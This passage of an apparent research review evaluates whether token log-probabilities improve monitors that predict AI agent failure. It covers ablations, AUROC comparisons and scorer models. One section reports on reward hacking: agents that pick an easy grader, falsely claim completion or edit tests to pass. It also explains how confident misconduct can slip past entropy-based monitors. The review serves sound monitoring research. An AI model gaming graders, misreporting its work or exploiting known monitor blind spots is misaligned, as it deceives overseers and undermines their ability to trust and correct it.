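| C | failed | 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| D | succeeded | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| E | succeeded | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| F | succeeded | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Surprisal alone ranks every failed run above every successful one, so its AUROC is 1.0. The monitor's AUROC is 0.78 because run C scores below D and E. Removing surprisal from the monitor changes its AUROC by exactly 0.000, even though a monitor that gave surprisal enough weight would have ranked all six runs correctly.

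Something like this may well happen in the real monitor, which scales each prediction error by the typical error on healthy runs. A tool's error flag is nearly always 0 on those runs, so a single tool failure can produce an enormous score. Surprisal varies even in healthy runs, so a large jump may be only a few times its typical error. The scores that Dubey plots for real runs span twelve orders of magnitude, so a moderate rise in surprisal would rarely produce the highest of the three channel scores. He doesn't report how often each channel scored highest.

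The ablation still implies that few failures in these runs raised surprisal sharply while leaving text and metadata normal. In such a failure, the surprisal channel would have been the highest, so removing it would have lost the detection. The ablation can't show whether log-probabilities help when combined with other moderate warnings, because the monitor uses only the maximum across its channels. Repeating the ablation on a monitor that adds its channels together, as CURA does, would test this.

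Counting which failures the monitor catches with and without surprisal would also help show whether log-probabilities catch anything that behaviour misses. Dubey made this kind of count when he compared the monitor with the simpler Mahalanobis detector. Of 1,002 planted failures, both caught 372, only the monitor caught 273, only the detector caught 57, and neither caught 300.

### Which failures the ablation covers

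The real-agent evaluation relies mostly on failures that Dubey planted in otherwise normal runs: loops, chains of tool errors, drift away from the goal, and corrupted or irrelevant tool results. Because the failures were planted, Dubey knows exactly when each one began. Planting them also reduces confounding by task difficulty, as long as the choice of runs to sabotage doesn't depend on that difficulty.

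But planted failures may be a poor test of log-probabilities. We expect low probabilities before a mistake mainly because the model was unsure what to do, as in the refund run. When a researcher corrupts a tool result, the model may copy the bad value with near certainty. A chain of tool errors shows up in the metadata whether or not the model was unsure. Most of these failures are either visible in behaviour or missed by both kinds of signal, so log-probabilities have little to add.

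Dubey also collected 30 runs without planted failures, sampled at a high temperature, and 11 of them failed. Seven agents stopped without finishing, three made up a count and one mixed in information that it hadn't retrieved. His behavioural monitors caught only one of the three made-up counts. Their AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing, so an operator would learn nothing from an ablation on them. Runs where the agent calculated a wrong total by itself would be a better test, since behavioural monitoring does detect some of those.

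The choice of models also limits the result. The models run locally, where log-probabilities are easiest to get, were Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Token probabilities could be more or less informative in a much larger model, and these runs cannot show which. A single author designed the monitor, planted the failures and ran the ablation, so a replication by another group would be worthwhile.

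Dubey's claim about providers is therefore too broad. The ablation is reasonable evidence that losing log-probabilities will do little harm to a monitor like his that is used mainly to catch loops and tool errors. It provides no evidence either way about whether log-probabilities help catch an agent that confidently refunds the wrong order.

### Log-probabilities compared with behaviour on a 7B agent

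Kumar and colleagues hosted UI-TARS-1.5-7B themselves, which gave them full access to its log-probabilities. The agent attempted the same 361 desktop tasks as their main agent and claimed success at the end of 214 runs, but 118 of those claims were false. The researchers tried several ways of summarising a run's log-probabilities, and the best distinguished false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687.

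The approximation above gives this figure an interval of about 0.62 to 0.76, so log-probabilities contained some information about which claims to believe. The true value may be a little lower, because the best of several attempts tends to owe something to luck. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as middling and worse than the results for several behavioural signals that need no access to the model.

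The paper doesn't report the behavioural scores for this task. The scores in its appendix are for predicting whether a run failed, over all 361 runs.

| Signal | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | task failure | 0.818 |
| Number of steps | task failure | 0.808 |
| Returning to earlier screens | task failure | 0.765 |
| Rate of new screens | task failure | 0.759 |
| Repeated actions | task failure | 0.746 |
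| Identical consecutive thoughts | task failure | 0.740 |
| Unusual next screen | task failure | 0.696 |
| Best log-probability summary | false completion claim | 0.687 |
| Unusual duration, output length or screen change | task failure | 0.675 |

Comparing the figures in the last column directly would put log-probabilities at an unfair disadvantage. This agent often failed by repeating itself until it reached the limit of 100 steps. It reached the limit in 147 runs, only 15 of which succeeded, and signals such as length and repetition can easily identify those failures. But the test on completion claims probably excludes these runs, since the 147 runs and the 214 in that test add up to the total of 361. The remaining runs ended on their own with a confident claim, and length and repetition may be much less useful for judging them. Some behavioural signals may still beat 0.687 on those runs,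 as the researchers report, but the size of the gap is unknown.

Kumar and colleagues measured log-probabilities on their own and didn't report adding them to the behavioural score or removing them from it, so this is also a comparison rather than an ablation. With an AUROC of 0.687, log-probabilities would be a poor replacement for behavioural monitoring. They could still be a useful addition if they caught false claims that the behavioural score misses, just as the unusual-screen signal improved the main agent's score more than stronger signals did.

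### Whether the signal is only a length effect

Kumar and colleagues report that, for the main agent, log-probabilities did not predict failure beyond "a length artifact". This is plausible because the agent's failed runs were much longer than its successful ones, and a sum or minimum of log-probabilities can simply reflect how long a run is.

The evidence for this result is very weak. It consists of a few short statements, with no AUROC or interval, and the researchers don't explain which summary of the log-probabilities they used or how they accounted for length. It is also unclear what log-probabilities they had. The main agent ran through a provider's API, and they write that the 7B agent, "unlike the API pipeline", gave them full access. Their list of the data recorded for each model call includes timing, token counts, reasoning text and tool calls, but not log-probabilities. This result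 alone is not a good reason for an operator to give up on log-probabilities.

Hathidara found evidence against a pure length effect in a different setting. He recorded runs of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in ALFWorld, TextWorld's text games and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. For each step, he tested how well the average token entropy predicted the run's outcome. He then removed the part of the entropy that could be predicted from the step number and output length.

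| Predictor of the run's outcome | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number and output length | 0.769 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| Log-probability of the step's text | 0.706 | 0.593 | 0.762 |
| Average token entropy | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Average token entropy, adjusted for step number and length | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.810 |

Most of entropy's signal remained after adjusting for step number and length in ALFWorld and WebShop, and about half remained in TextWorld. So entropy can contain information about success that step number and length don't. But these two measurements, which don't require log-probabilities, predicted success better than unadjusted entropy in all three environments. Hathidara doesn't report a predictor that combines them with entropy, and neither measurement covers errors or repeated actions, which a fuller behavioural monitor would include. The gain from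 adding entropy to such a monitor could therefore be anywhere from zero to substantial.

The adjusted figures are also less certain than they look. Each game has only one recorded run, so attempts at the same task can't be compared, and entropy may partly reflect which games were hard. The intervals are too narrow because they treat the steps of a run as independent, and the WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successes.

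The result also held only for the original model. Hathidara then trained the model to state better-calibrated confidence, and its token entropy fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. After training, low entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.660 in ALFWorld, but 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, where the model now tended to be more certain on the steps of failed runs than on those of successful ones. In those two environments, a monitor that still treated low entropy as a good sign would have done worse than guessing, and removing the signal would have improved it.

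## Where log-probabilities did predict agent failure or misconduct

Several research groups have found that log-probabilities predict agent failure better than chance, usually with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. Their agents mostly answered questions or wrote code, and some used larger models than the agents in the discouraging studies. But the researchers usually compared log-probabilities with other confidence measures rather than with the agent's behaviour, so it is unclear how much log-probabilities would add to a behavioural monitor. There is also some evidence on misconduct, where low uncertainty can mislead because a model may assign a high probability to a harmful action.

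### Stopping failing agents to save energy

Pham and colleagues tested AgentStop on agents running on a laptop, where failed runs drain the battery. Some agents searched the web to answer questions from FRAMES and SimpleQA. Each SimpleQA question can be answered from a single document. The researchers excluded any questions the model could answer without the internet. Another agent fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. The larger models have 30 billion parameters but use only about 3 billion for each token.

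| Model | Task | Runs | Success rate | AgentStop's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B | FRAMES | 668 | 62% | 0.6 to 0.7 in the first four or five steps |
| Qwen3, 30B | SimpleQA | 3,525 | 86% | 0.6 to 0.7 in the first four or five steps |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | FRAMES | 746 | 21% | no better than guessing |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | SimpleQA | 4,231 | 73% | no better than guessing |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 19% | 0.6 to 0.7 in the first ten steps |

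AgentStop's classifiers are boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Since each classifier scores only runs that have reached the same step, the number of steps can't explain the AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7, but the number of tokens could still explain part of it.

With the 1.7B model, failed and successful runs had similar log-probabilities. Pham and colleagues suggest that the larger model expresses its confidence more clearly. But the trees also had the small model's token counts and overlaps, which evidently didn't help predict its failures either, so the problem wasn't specific to log-probabilities.

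Even an AUROC of 0.7 can be useful for saving energy. Pham and colleagues count all the energy used in a failed run as wasted, so stopping a run that would have succeeded adds to the waste, and a supervisor that stops too many runs can waste more energy than it saves. On the 668 FRAMES questions, stopping runs at step 5 reduced the waste by 22.0%, from 89.5 to 69.8 watt-hours. The agent lost about seven of its 414 successes (1.6%). The energy saved is 20% to 40% of a laptop battery's capacity.

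Simpler ways of saving energy did worse than AgentStop. Telling the agent to be concise cut waste by 17.5% and lost 3.3% of successes, and giving it a tool for ending its own run cut waste by 17.1% and lost 6.5%. AgentStop also cut waste by about 25% on SimpleQA and by 18% to 19% on the coding tasks, losing less than 5% of successes in both cases. These figures come from replaying recorded runs at many thresholds, so an operator, who has to choose a threshold in advance, may save less.

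Part of the energy saving on FRAMES comes from waiting until step 5. Successful runs usually take two to four steps, so a run still going after five is likely to fail, and stopping such runs at random would also save some energy. Pham and colleagues therefore compared AgentStop with random stopping, and with thresholds on the lowest and the average log-probability of the latest step. AgentStop did better than all of these on FRAMES, and also on the coding tasks from the third step onwards. On SimpleQA, the log-probability thresholds came fairly close to AgentStop.

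### Why an important feature may be unnecessary

The two or three smallest log-probabilities of each step generally influenced AgentStop's predictions the most, followed by the token count or the overlap, and then the other log-probabilities. Pham and colleagues ranked these features by the average size of their SHAP values over many runs. A SHAP value measures how far a feature moves the prediction for one run away from the average prediction.

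This ranking doesn't show that AgentStop needs log-probabilities. Suppose the trees raise a run's predicted risk from 0.4 to 0.7 whenever its smallest log-probability is very low. SHAP attributes the whole increase to the log-probability, even if retrained trees could make the same predictions from the token count. SHAP values also don't depend on whether the predictions are right, so a feature that moved many predictions in the wrong direction would still rank as important.

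The researchers hand-designed a list of features other than log-probabilities and dropped those that didn't meaningfully improve AUROC, which left only token count and overlap. This suggests that these two behavioural features improve prediction beyond what log-probabilities achieve alone. The paper reports no version of AgentStop without log-probabilities, so it doesn't show whether log-probabilities improve on the behavioural features alone.

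Pham and colleagues published their recorded runs, so anyone could run this test by training new trees on behavioural features alone. The training would take little computing, whereas repeating the agent runs would take up to a day for FRAMES and about five days for the coding tasks. The new trees should also be given tool errors, which AgentStop doesn't use.

### Judging finished runs with HTC

HTC scores only finished runs, so it can't stop an agent early, but it could help an operator decide whether to trust an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks with an agent that writes Python code to search the web and do calculations. They mainly used GPT-4.1, and found similar improvements over simpler confidence scores for five other models on SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

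The table gives AUROCs for SimpleQA, for graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and for very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Score | Needs log-probabilities? | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the agent | no | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Average token confidence, last step | yes | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Average token confidence, whole run | yes | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
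| HTC, all 48 features | yes | 0.727 | 0.704 | 0.617 |
| HTC, reduced feature set | yes | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

HTC beat all of these baselines. Only stated confidence, where the agent ends its answer with a percentage, works without log-probabilities, and it is still a measure of confidence. Zhang and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees and a Gaussian process, which all used either raw log-probabilities or HTC's own features. None of the baselines used tool errors or repeated actions, so the comparison doesn't show whether HTC would beat a behavioural monitor.

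On the other five benchmarks, the reduced version's AUROC ranged from 0.665 on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, to 0.816 on a set of competition maths problems. GAIA is probably the benchmark closest to everyday agent work, since many of its tasks involve planning across several tools, websites and documents. HTC scored 0.686 on GAIA, compared with 0.607 for last-step confidence.

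HTC's largest improvements were in calibration, which means how closely its stated chances match the actual success rates. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting runs into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of successes:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

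Here $n_m$ is the number of runs in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. If 100 runs all have a confidence of 0.9 and 60 succeed, the ECE is 0.3. On HLE, the ECE was 0.686 for last-step confidence and 0.031 for HTC.

Much of this apparent large improvement probably comes from learning how hard HLE is. The scores suggest that the agent solved only about one question in ten. A predictor that gave every run a 10% chance of success would have an ECE close to zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the last-step scores with temperature scaling, but this only reduced the ECE to 0.436. In its usual form, temperature scaling can lower a high confidence towards 0.5 but never below it, so it can't bring high scores down to a success rate of about 10%.

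One of the paper's examples shows the same problem. The agent answered an HLE question about the frequency of the last note of the German folk song "Hänschen klein", tuned in pure intervals. Its answer was wrong, but its last-step confidence was 0.973. HTC estimated a 5% chance that the answer was right. That estimate is better, but a low score would be appropriate for most answers on a benchmark this hard.

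### HTC's ablation by feature group

Zhang and colleagues also retrained HTC on different groups of features, using 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks. One group contains only step and token counts, so this is the closest they came to testing whether log-probabilities improve on predictions made from behaviour alone.

| Features | Number | Needs log-probabilities? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step and token counts | 5 | no | 0.783 |
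| Changes in confidence | 19 | yes | 0.794 |
| First and last steps | 14 | yes | 0.823 |
| Average level and variation | 10 | yes | 0.828 |
| Everything except the counts | 43 | yes | 0.842 |
| Everything | 48 | yes | 0.843 |

Adding log-probabilities to the counts raised the AUROC by 0.060, several times the 0.01 or 0.02 gain that would be hard to detect in most agent studies. Removing the counts from the full set lowered the AUROC by only 0.001.

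Pooling benchmarks inflates these figures, so the gain from log-probabilities may be much smaller within a single benchmark. HTC's AUROC was 0.843 on the pooled runs, but it averaged 0.707 when Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on each of the same seven benchmarks separately. The gap probably reflects the task-difficulty effect that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe, since the agent solved most of the maths problems and few of the HLE questions. Part of the 0.060 gain from log-probabilities may have come from making the benchmarks easier to tell apart.

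Some of the gain could also come from a better measure of length. HTC's "attention entropy" is close to the logarithm of a step's token count, while the count features use the raw count. A logistic regression on the raw count gives each extra token the same effect on the log-odds, whether the step has 40 tokens or 4,000. If the logarithm fits the data better, the log-probability features would improve the AUROC even if the log-probabilities contained no useful information.

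One length feature, the variation in token count between steps, also came first in five of the 40 rankings of individual features across the eight benchmarks, tying with one log-probability feature for the most first places. The ablation is still some evidence that log-probabilities add predictive information beyond length on these tasks. Measuring how much they add would require repeating the ablation within each benchmark, with the logarithm of length among the behavioural features.

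### What activations contain that log-probabilities miss

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* compares HTC and average token probability with two classifiers that use the model's activations. Three open coding models attempted 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 small Python tasks, with at most ten turns for each. Automatic tests graded the results, which avoids the errors a model grader can make.

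One of the activation classifiers measures how far the model's internal vector moves between points in a run, for example from the end of its reasoning to the end of its action. The other averages the final-layer vectors from the end of every action in the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Model | Task | Average token probability | HTC | Movement of activations | Activations at actions |
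|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| | SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| | Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| | SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| | Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| | SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
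| | Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

Activations at actions beat HTC in eight of the nine settings. Their average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.70 for HTC and 0.55 for average token probability. The movement of activations averaged 0.70, the same as HTC. The paper emphasises that an activation method came first in every setting, but this depends on taking the better of the two methods each time. The Bash results are imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.035 for HTC on the 14B model, but the gap of 0.099 on the same model's SQL tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

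Activations can be more predictive than log-probabilities because a log-probability keeps very little of the information in the model's internal vector. A vector of 5,120 numbers may represent the task, recent errors and what the model has already tried. The final layer turns this vector into a probability for each possible next token, and the log-probability records only the one for the token the model wrote. When a model finishes a database query, the next piece of syntax may be almost certain whether or not the query answers the question. Its log-probability would then be nearly the same in both cases, but the vectors could differ in ways that predict success.

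Another problem with average token probability is that it combines reasoning and actions. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) traces token entropy through 250 successful and 250 failed runs of a coding agent. Entropy was high during reasoning and dropped sharply when the action began. The difference in entropy between successful and failed runs went in opposite directions in the reasoning and the action. Averaging over both would partly cancel out that difference, which supports scoring them separately.

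HTC's lead over average probability may come partly from run length, because HTC also uses step and token counts, and a run that continues to the ten-turn limit has probably failed. With DeepSeek-Coder, average probability was close to useless on all three tasks, yet HTC scored between 0.645 and 0.726 on the same runs. The paper has no length-only baseline, so it doesn't show how much of HTC's score came from length. The DeepSeek results also show that a well-calibrated score can be poor at separating successful runs from failed ones. On the Python tasks, average probability had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520, barely above chance.

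Activations could also contain information about which tasks are hard. Each model attempted each task once, so the researchers couldn't compare good and bad attempts at the same task. They also didn't compare activations with behavioural signals. Ruan and colleagues made that comparison in six settings and found that activations predicted failure before behavioural features became comparably informative. Their "surface" monitor included the average log-probability of an action, so log-probabilities evidently weren't enough to make it as informative as activations early on.

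Operators who host their own models can get log-probabilities for every token, but they can also get activations, which may be more useful. The main difficulty is engineering, because fast serving software normally discards them. Once the activation vector is available, the action classifier runs in less than 0.05 milliseconds. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* doesn't test a classifier that combines activations with log-probabilities, so log-probabilities might still add useful information.

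### Token entropy and reward hacking

Reward hacking is a form of misconduct in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended task. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested whether token entropy helps predict it. They modified ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, so that an agent could also choose an easy grader or claim to have finished. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models on harmless examples, reward-hacking examples, or a mix of both.

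The monitor uses each step's reasoning to predict whether the agent's next action will be risky. For every reasoning token, it records the entropy and an activation score, which estimates from the model's internal vectors how closely the model resembles one trained to hack. A logistic regression then makes the prediction from summaries of both, such as the average, the final value and the trend near the end. One version also uses context, including the step number, the previous action and whether an exploit is available.

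Exploits made up only 2.5% of the Qwen steps, so the main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This is the average share of flagged steps that are risky as the threshold drops to catch more risky steps. A random ranking's AUPRC equals the overall share of risky steps, which is 0.025 for exploits and 0.530 for "bad" actions, a broader group that includes invalid and unhelpful actions.

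| Target | Signals | AUROC | AUPRC | Gain over random | Share caught by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | activation | 0.565 | 0.549 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Bad action | entropy | 0.601 | 0.632 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Bad action | activation, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | activation | 0.769 | 0.134 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | activation and entropy | 0.744 | 0.156 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
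| Exploit | activation, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.137 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

Entropy was clearly more useful than the activation score for predicting bad actions, many of which were probably ordinary mistakes. For predicting exploits, adding entropy to the activation score raised AUPRC from 0.134 to 0.156 but lowered AUROC from 0.769 to 0.744. Entropy probably moved some exploits to the top of the ranking, where changes affect AUPRC most, and moved others further down. An operator who flagged the riskiest 20% of steps would have caught about 125 of the 184 exploits with the activation score alone, and about 113 after adding entropy.

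The comparison between activation alone and activation with entropy is the only test here of how removing entropy affects results for exploits. Wilhelm and Kao report no score for the full monitor without entropy, so it is unknown how much entropy adds when context is also used. They also tested only one combination of activation and entropy on WebShop, the simulated shopping site.

Even the activation result may not reflect an ability to spot individual exploits. Exploits made up 45% of actions in a Qwen model trained on the mixture called Mix50, but only 2% in the version trained only on reward hacking and 0.3% in the harmless version. The researchers pooled the versions, so a monitor could do well partly by recognising Mix50. The best reported result for exploits within Mix50 covers only 39 of them, and it came from a monitor that used the activation score without entropy.

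### Misconduct with high confidence

Models trained on hacking data had lower average token entropy than the harmless ones, meaning their predictions were more certain. In Qwen, entropy was 0.589 for the harmless model and 0.465 for both Mix50 and the version trained only on hacking. Llama and Falcon showed the same pattern. A monitor that treated high entropy as a warning sign would therefore have rated the hacking models as safer. The two hacking versions of Qwen also couldn't be told apart by entropy, although Mix50 exploited the environment more than 20 times as often as the other.

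This makes sense because training raises the probability of actions that resemble the training examples or earned a reward, whether or not anybody would approve of them. If the refund agent's training rewarded it for closing complaints quickly, it could learn to announce a refund without issuing one, and give every token of the false message a probability close to 1. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction on a web page could copy the attacker's address with similarly high probability. Entropy can also be high when a model behaves well, for example when it gives similar probabilities to following a suspicious instruction and refusing it.

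Some ways of using log-probabilities can't detect this kind of behaviour. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a monitor that adds each token's log-probability to the entropy at that position. Entropy is the average negative log-probability, so the sum averages zero if the model samples from its own probabilities, however confident it is and whatever it is doing. When a model repeats itself with near certainty, the log-probability and the entropy are both close to zero at every token. In a test on artificial token streams, this monitor raised an alarm on 42% of confident loops and 63% of healthy streams. The paper proposes checking for repetition separately, which requires only the text.

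Misconduct can also corrupt a failure predictor's training labels. An agent that cheats a grader gets a passing grade, so its run is labeled a success. If a coding agent passes its tests by editing them, a classifier like AgentStop would learn to classify such runs as successes, and a monitor fitted to successful runs would include them in its baseline. Better log-probabilities wouldn't fix this. The operator needs labels from someone who checked how the agent got its result, or a direct check for forbidden actions, such as editing the test files.

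### How these settings differ from those of the null results

The studies with encouraging results differ from the discouraging ones in several ways.

| Setting | Model | Run length | Result for log-probabilities | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStop, web questions | Qwen3, 30B | up to 11 steps | AUROC 0.6 to 0.7 | simpler log-probability rules, random stopping |
| AgentStop, coding | Qwen3-Coder, 30B | up to 60 steps counted | AUROC 0.6 to 0.7 | simpler log-probability rules, random stopping |
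| HTC, questions and reasoning | mainly GPT-4.1 | varies by task | AUROC 0.64 to 0.82 | stated confidence, other log-probability scores |
| HTC, short coding tasks | 6.7B to 14B | up to 10 turns | AUROC 0.58 to 0.80 | average token probability, activations |
| False completion claims on desktop tasks | UI-TARS, 7B | up to 100 steps | AUROC 0.687 | behavioural signals |
| Mostly planted failures | 3B to 8B where named | mixed | AUROC change of 0.000 when removed | the same monitor without log-probabilities |

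The AUROCs are similar in both groups of studies. The 0.687 that Kumar and colleagues got on desktop tasks would be an ordinary result for AgentStop or HTC. It was disappointing only compared with behavioural signals, as was token entropy in Hathidara's tests of the original model. The choice of baseline therefore explains much of the apparent disagreement, and AgentStop and HTC might look less impressive if compared with a good behavioural monitor.

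Model size may also matter. AgentStop worked with a 30B model and failed with a 1.7B one, and Dubey removed log-probabilities only from monitors of fairly small models, judging by those the paper names. But size can't be the whole explanation, because HTC reached 0.800 with a 7B model on database queries. Removing log-probabilities from a monitor of a large model would help settle how much size matters.

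Log-probabilities could plausibly add more to a behavioural monitor on short runs than on long ones. A failing desktop agent could repeat itself for up to 100 steps, which gives the monitor many chances to detect the failure, but a web question that takes three steps leaves little time for loops or repeated errors.

The results conflict on when in a run log-probabilities are most useful. *Last Step Matters* finds that uncertainty separates failed from successful long runs mainly near the end, and recommends using final-step confidence to decide whether to try again. In AgentStop's coding runs, the difference between failed and successful runs was clearest in the first ten steps. This early signal may reflect how hard each bug was, since the agent attempted each one only once. If so, it would still help save energy by identifying hopeless tasks to abandon early, but it wouldn't help an operator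 choose between two attempts at the same bug.

The studies also differ in the kind of failure. AgentStop and HTC had to predict mistakes that agents made on their own, some of which probably began with an uncertain choice. Dubey mostly planted the failures, and a planted failure may give the model no reason to be uncertain.

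## Scoring a closed agent's actions with another model's log-probabilities

An operator whose agent runs on a closed model can still use log-probabilities by having a second model rate the agent's actions. Zhao and colleagues run an open-weight model, the scorer, alongside the agent. When the agent proposes a tool call, the scorer receives the call along with the agent's context and tool descriptions, and rates the call using its own token probabilities. This requires no training and no access to the agent's model. In their tests, the scorer's ratings usually separated correct calls from wrong ones better than the agent's stated confidence did, though often by a small margin.

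The score is based on the probability the scorer assigns to the call, so it doesn't measure the agent's uncertainty. In the refund run, the agent gave the wrong order number a probability of 0.245. If it had given that number a probability of 0.999, the text of the call would be the same, and so would the score. This helps when an agent is confidently wrong, because a different model may still give the call a low probability. But the score can miss an error the agent was unsure about if the scorer would have made the same mistake.

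An earlier method, in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023), paired GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions with Llama 2's confidence in its own answers. This worked better than GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of 12 datasets, apparently because the same questions were hard for both models. But Llama 2's confidence did not depend on GPT-4's answer, so it measured the difficulty of the question. Zhao and colleagues' scorer rates the call itself, so it can in principle distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

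### Four readings of the scorer

The simplest reading is the verdict. The operator shows the scorer the call, asks "is this correct?", and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$v = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

The probability the scorer assigns to YES is more useful than a sampled YES or NO. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, point out that a sampled answer discards most of the information needed to rank cases, since it doesn't distinguish one YES from another. The scorer may also do better without reasoning first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning often concentrates a judge's probability on one score, and that removing it often improved the judgments.

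The second reading is the likelihood of the argument values. The scorer processes the agent's call as if it had written the call itself, a technique called teacher forcing, and the operator averages the log-probabilities of the value tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(a_i \mid r, c, a_{<i})$$

Here $r$ is the user's request, $c$ is the rest of the context, and $a_{<i}$ is the part of the call before token $i$.

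The third reading, request-PMI (pointwise mutual information), corrects for generic argument values by subtracting the likelihood of the same values with the request withheld:

$$\text{PMI} = L - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(a_i \mid c, a_{<i})$$

The last reading, tool-choice competition, tests whether the scorer prefers the agent's tool $f$ to $k$ rival tools $g_1, \dots, g_k$. It can be written as a share of their total probability:

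$$t = \frac{P(f)}{P(f) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(g_j)}$$

Here are the first three readings for the refund call, with invented probabilities. The scorer splits the order number into two tokens, and the list of orders stays in the context when the request is withheld.

| | Refund of 4471 (wrong) | Refund of 4417 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of YES and NO | 0.12 and 0.48 | 0.54 and 0.06 |
| **Verdict** | **0.20** | **0.90** |
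| Token probabilities with the request | 0.98 and 0.10 | 0.98 and 0.85 |
| **Argument likelihood** | **−1.16** | **−0.09** |
| Token probabilities without the request | 0.98 and 0.33 | 0.98 and 0.33 |
| Average log-probability without the request | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| **Request-PMI** | **−0.60** | **+0.47** |

Without the request, the scorer should give the three orders similar probabilities. Adding the customer's request for a refund on her March kettle makes 4471 less likely and 4417 more likely, so request-PMI is negative for the wrong order and positive for the right one. If the call also had the argument `reason="customer request"`, that value might have a probability of 0.9 with or without her message, so its PMI would be zero despite its high likelihood. Tool-choice competition wouldn't catch the wrong order number, because `refund` is the right tool.

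The verdict is the easiest reading to get from a commercial API because it needs log-probabilities only for a token the scorer generates, while the likelihood readings need them for text the operator supplies. For this reason, *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) had to switch to a yes-or-no question for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It got no usable log-probabilities from the other closed endpoints it tried. An operator who hosts the scorer can use all four readings.

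### What each reading catches

Zhao and colleagues tested five agents from three model families on tasks where a program can check the result, such as by running unit tests or comparing the agent's call with a known correct one. The table gives AUROCs for ranking correct actions above wrong ones, mostly with Qwen3-32B scoring the actions of A1, the paper's label for one of its two closed models. BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

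| Task | Verdict | Argument likelihood | Request-PMI | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (writing code to operate simulated apps) | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL, base tasks | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
| BFCL, short structured calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| BFCL, a required argument missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |
| NESTFUL (sequences of dependent calls) | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
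| xLAM (single calls) | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

The verdict did best where the scorer could judge the action as a whole, as on AppWorld, and performed close to chance when a required argument was missing. Argument likelihood was better at finding wrong values. On NESTFUL, its correlation with the measured accuracy of the arguments was 0.41, compared with 0.02 for the verdict. In a BFCL test of wrong function choices, tool-choice competition scored 0.681 with four rival tools, compared with 0.592 for the verdict and 0.624 for the agent's stated confidence.

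An operator usually won't know in advance which part of a call is wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend ranking calls separately by the verdict and by argument likelihood, then averaging the two ranks. The operator needs some labelled calls to check whether high values of each measure indicate correct or wrong calls, since a high likelihood sometimes goes with wrong ones.

They calculate that across six settings this combination is never more than 0.019 AUROC below the best option, whereas the verdict alone can be 0.180 below it and argument likelihood alone 0.165. The 0.019 is too favourable for a simple average, because for the tasks with a missing argument the calculation apparently uses a trained combination that scored 0.697, while simple averaging scored about 0.62. Using 0.62 instead, the largest shortfall would be about 0.08, still much smaller than with either signal alone.

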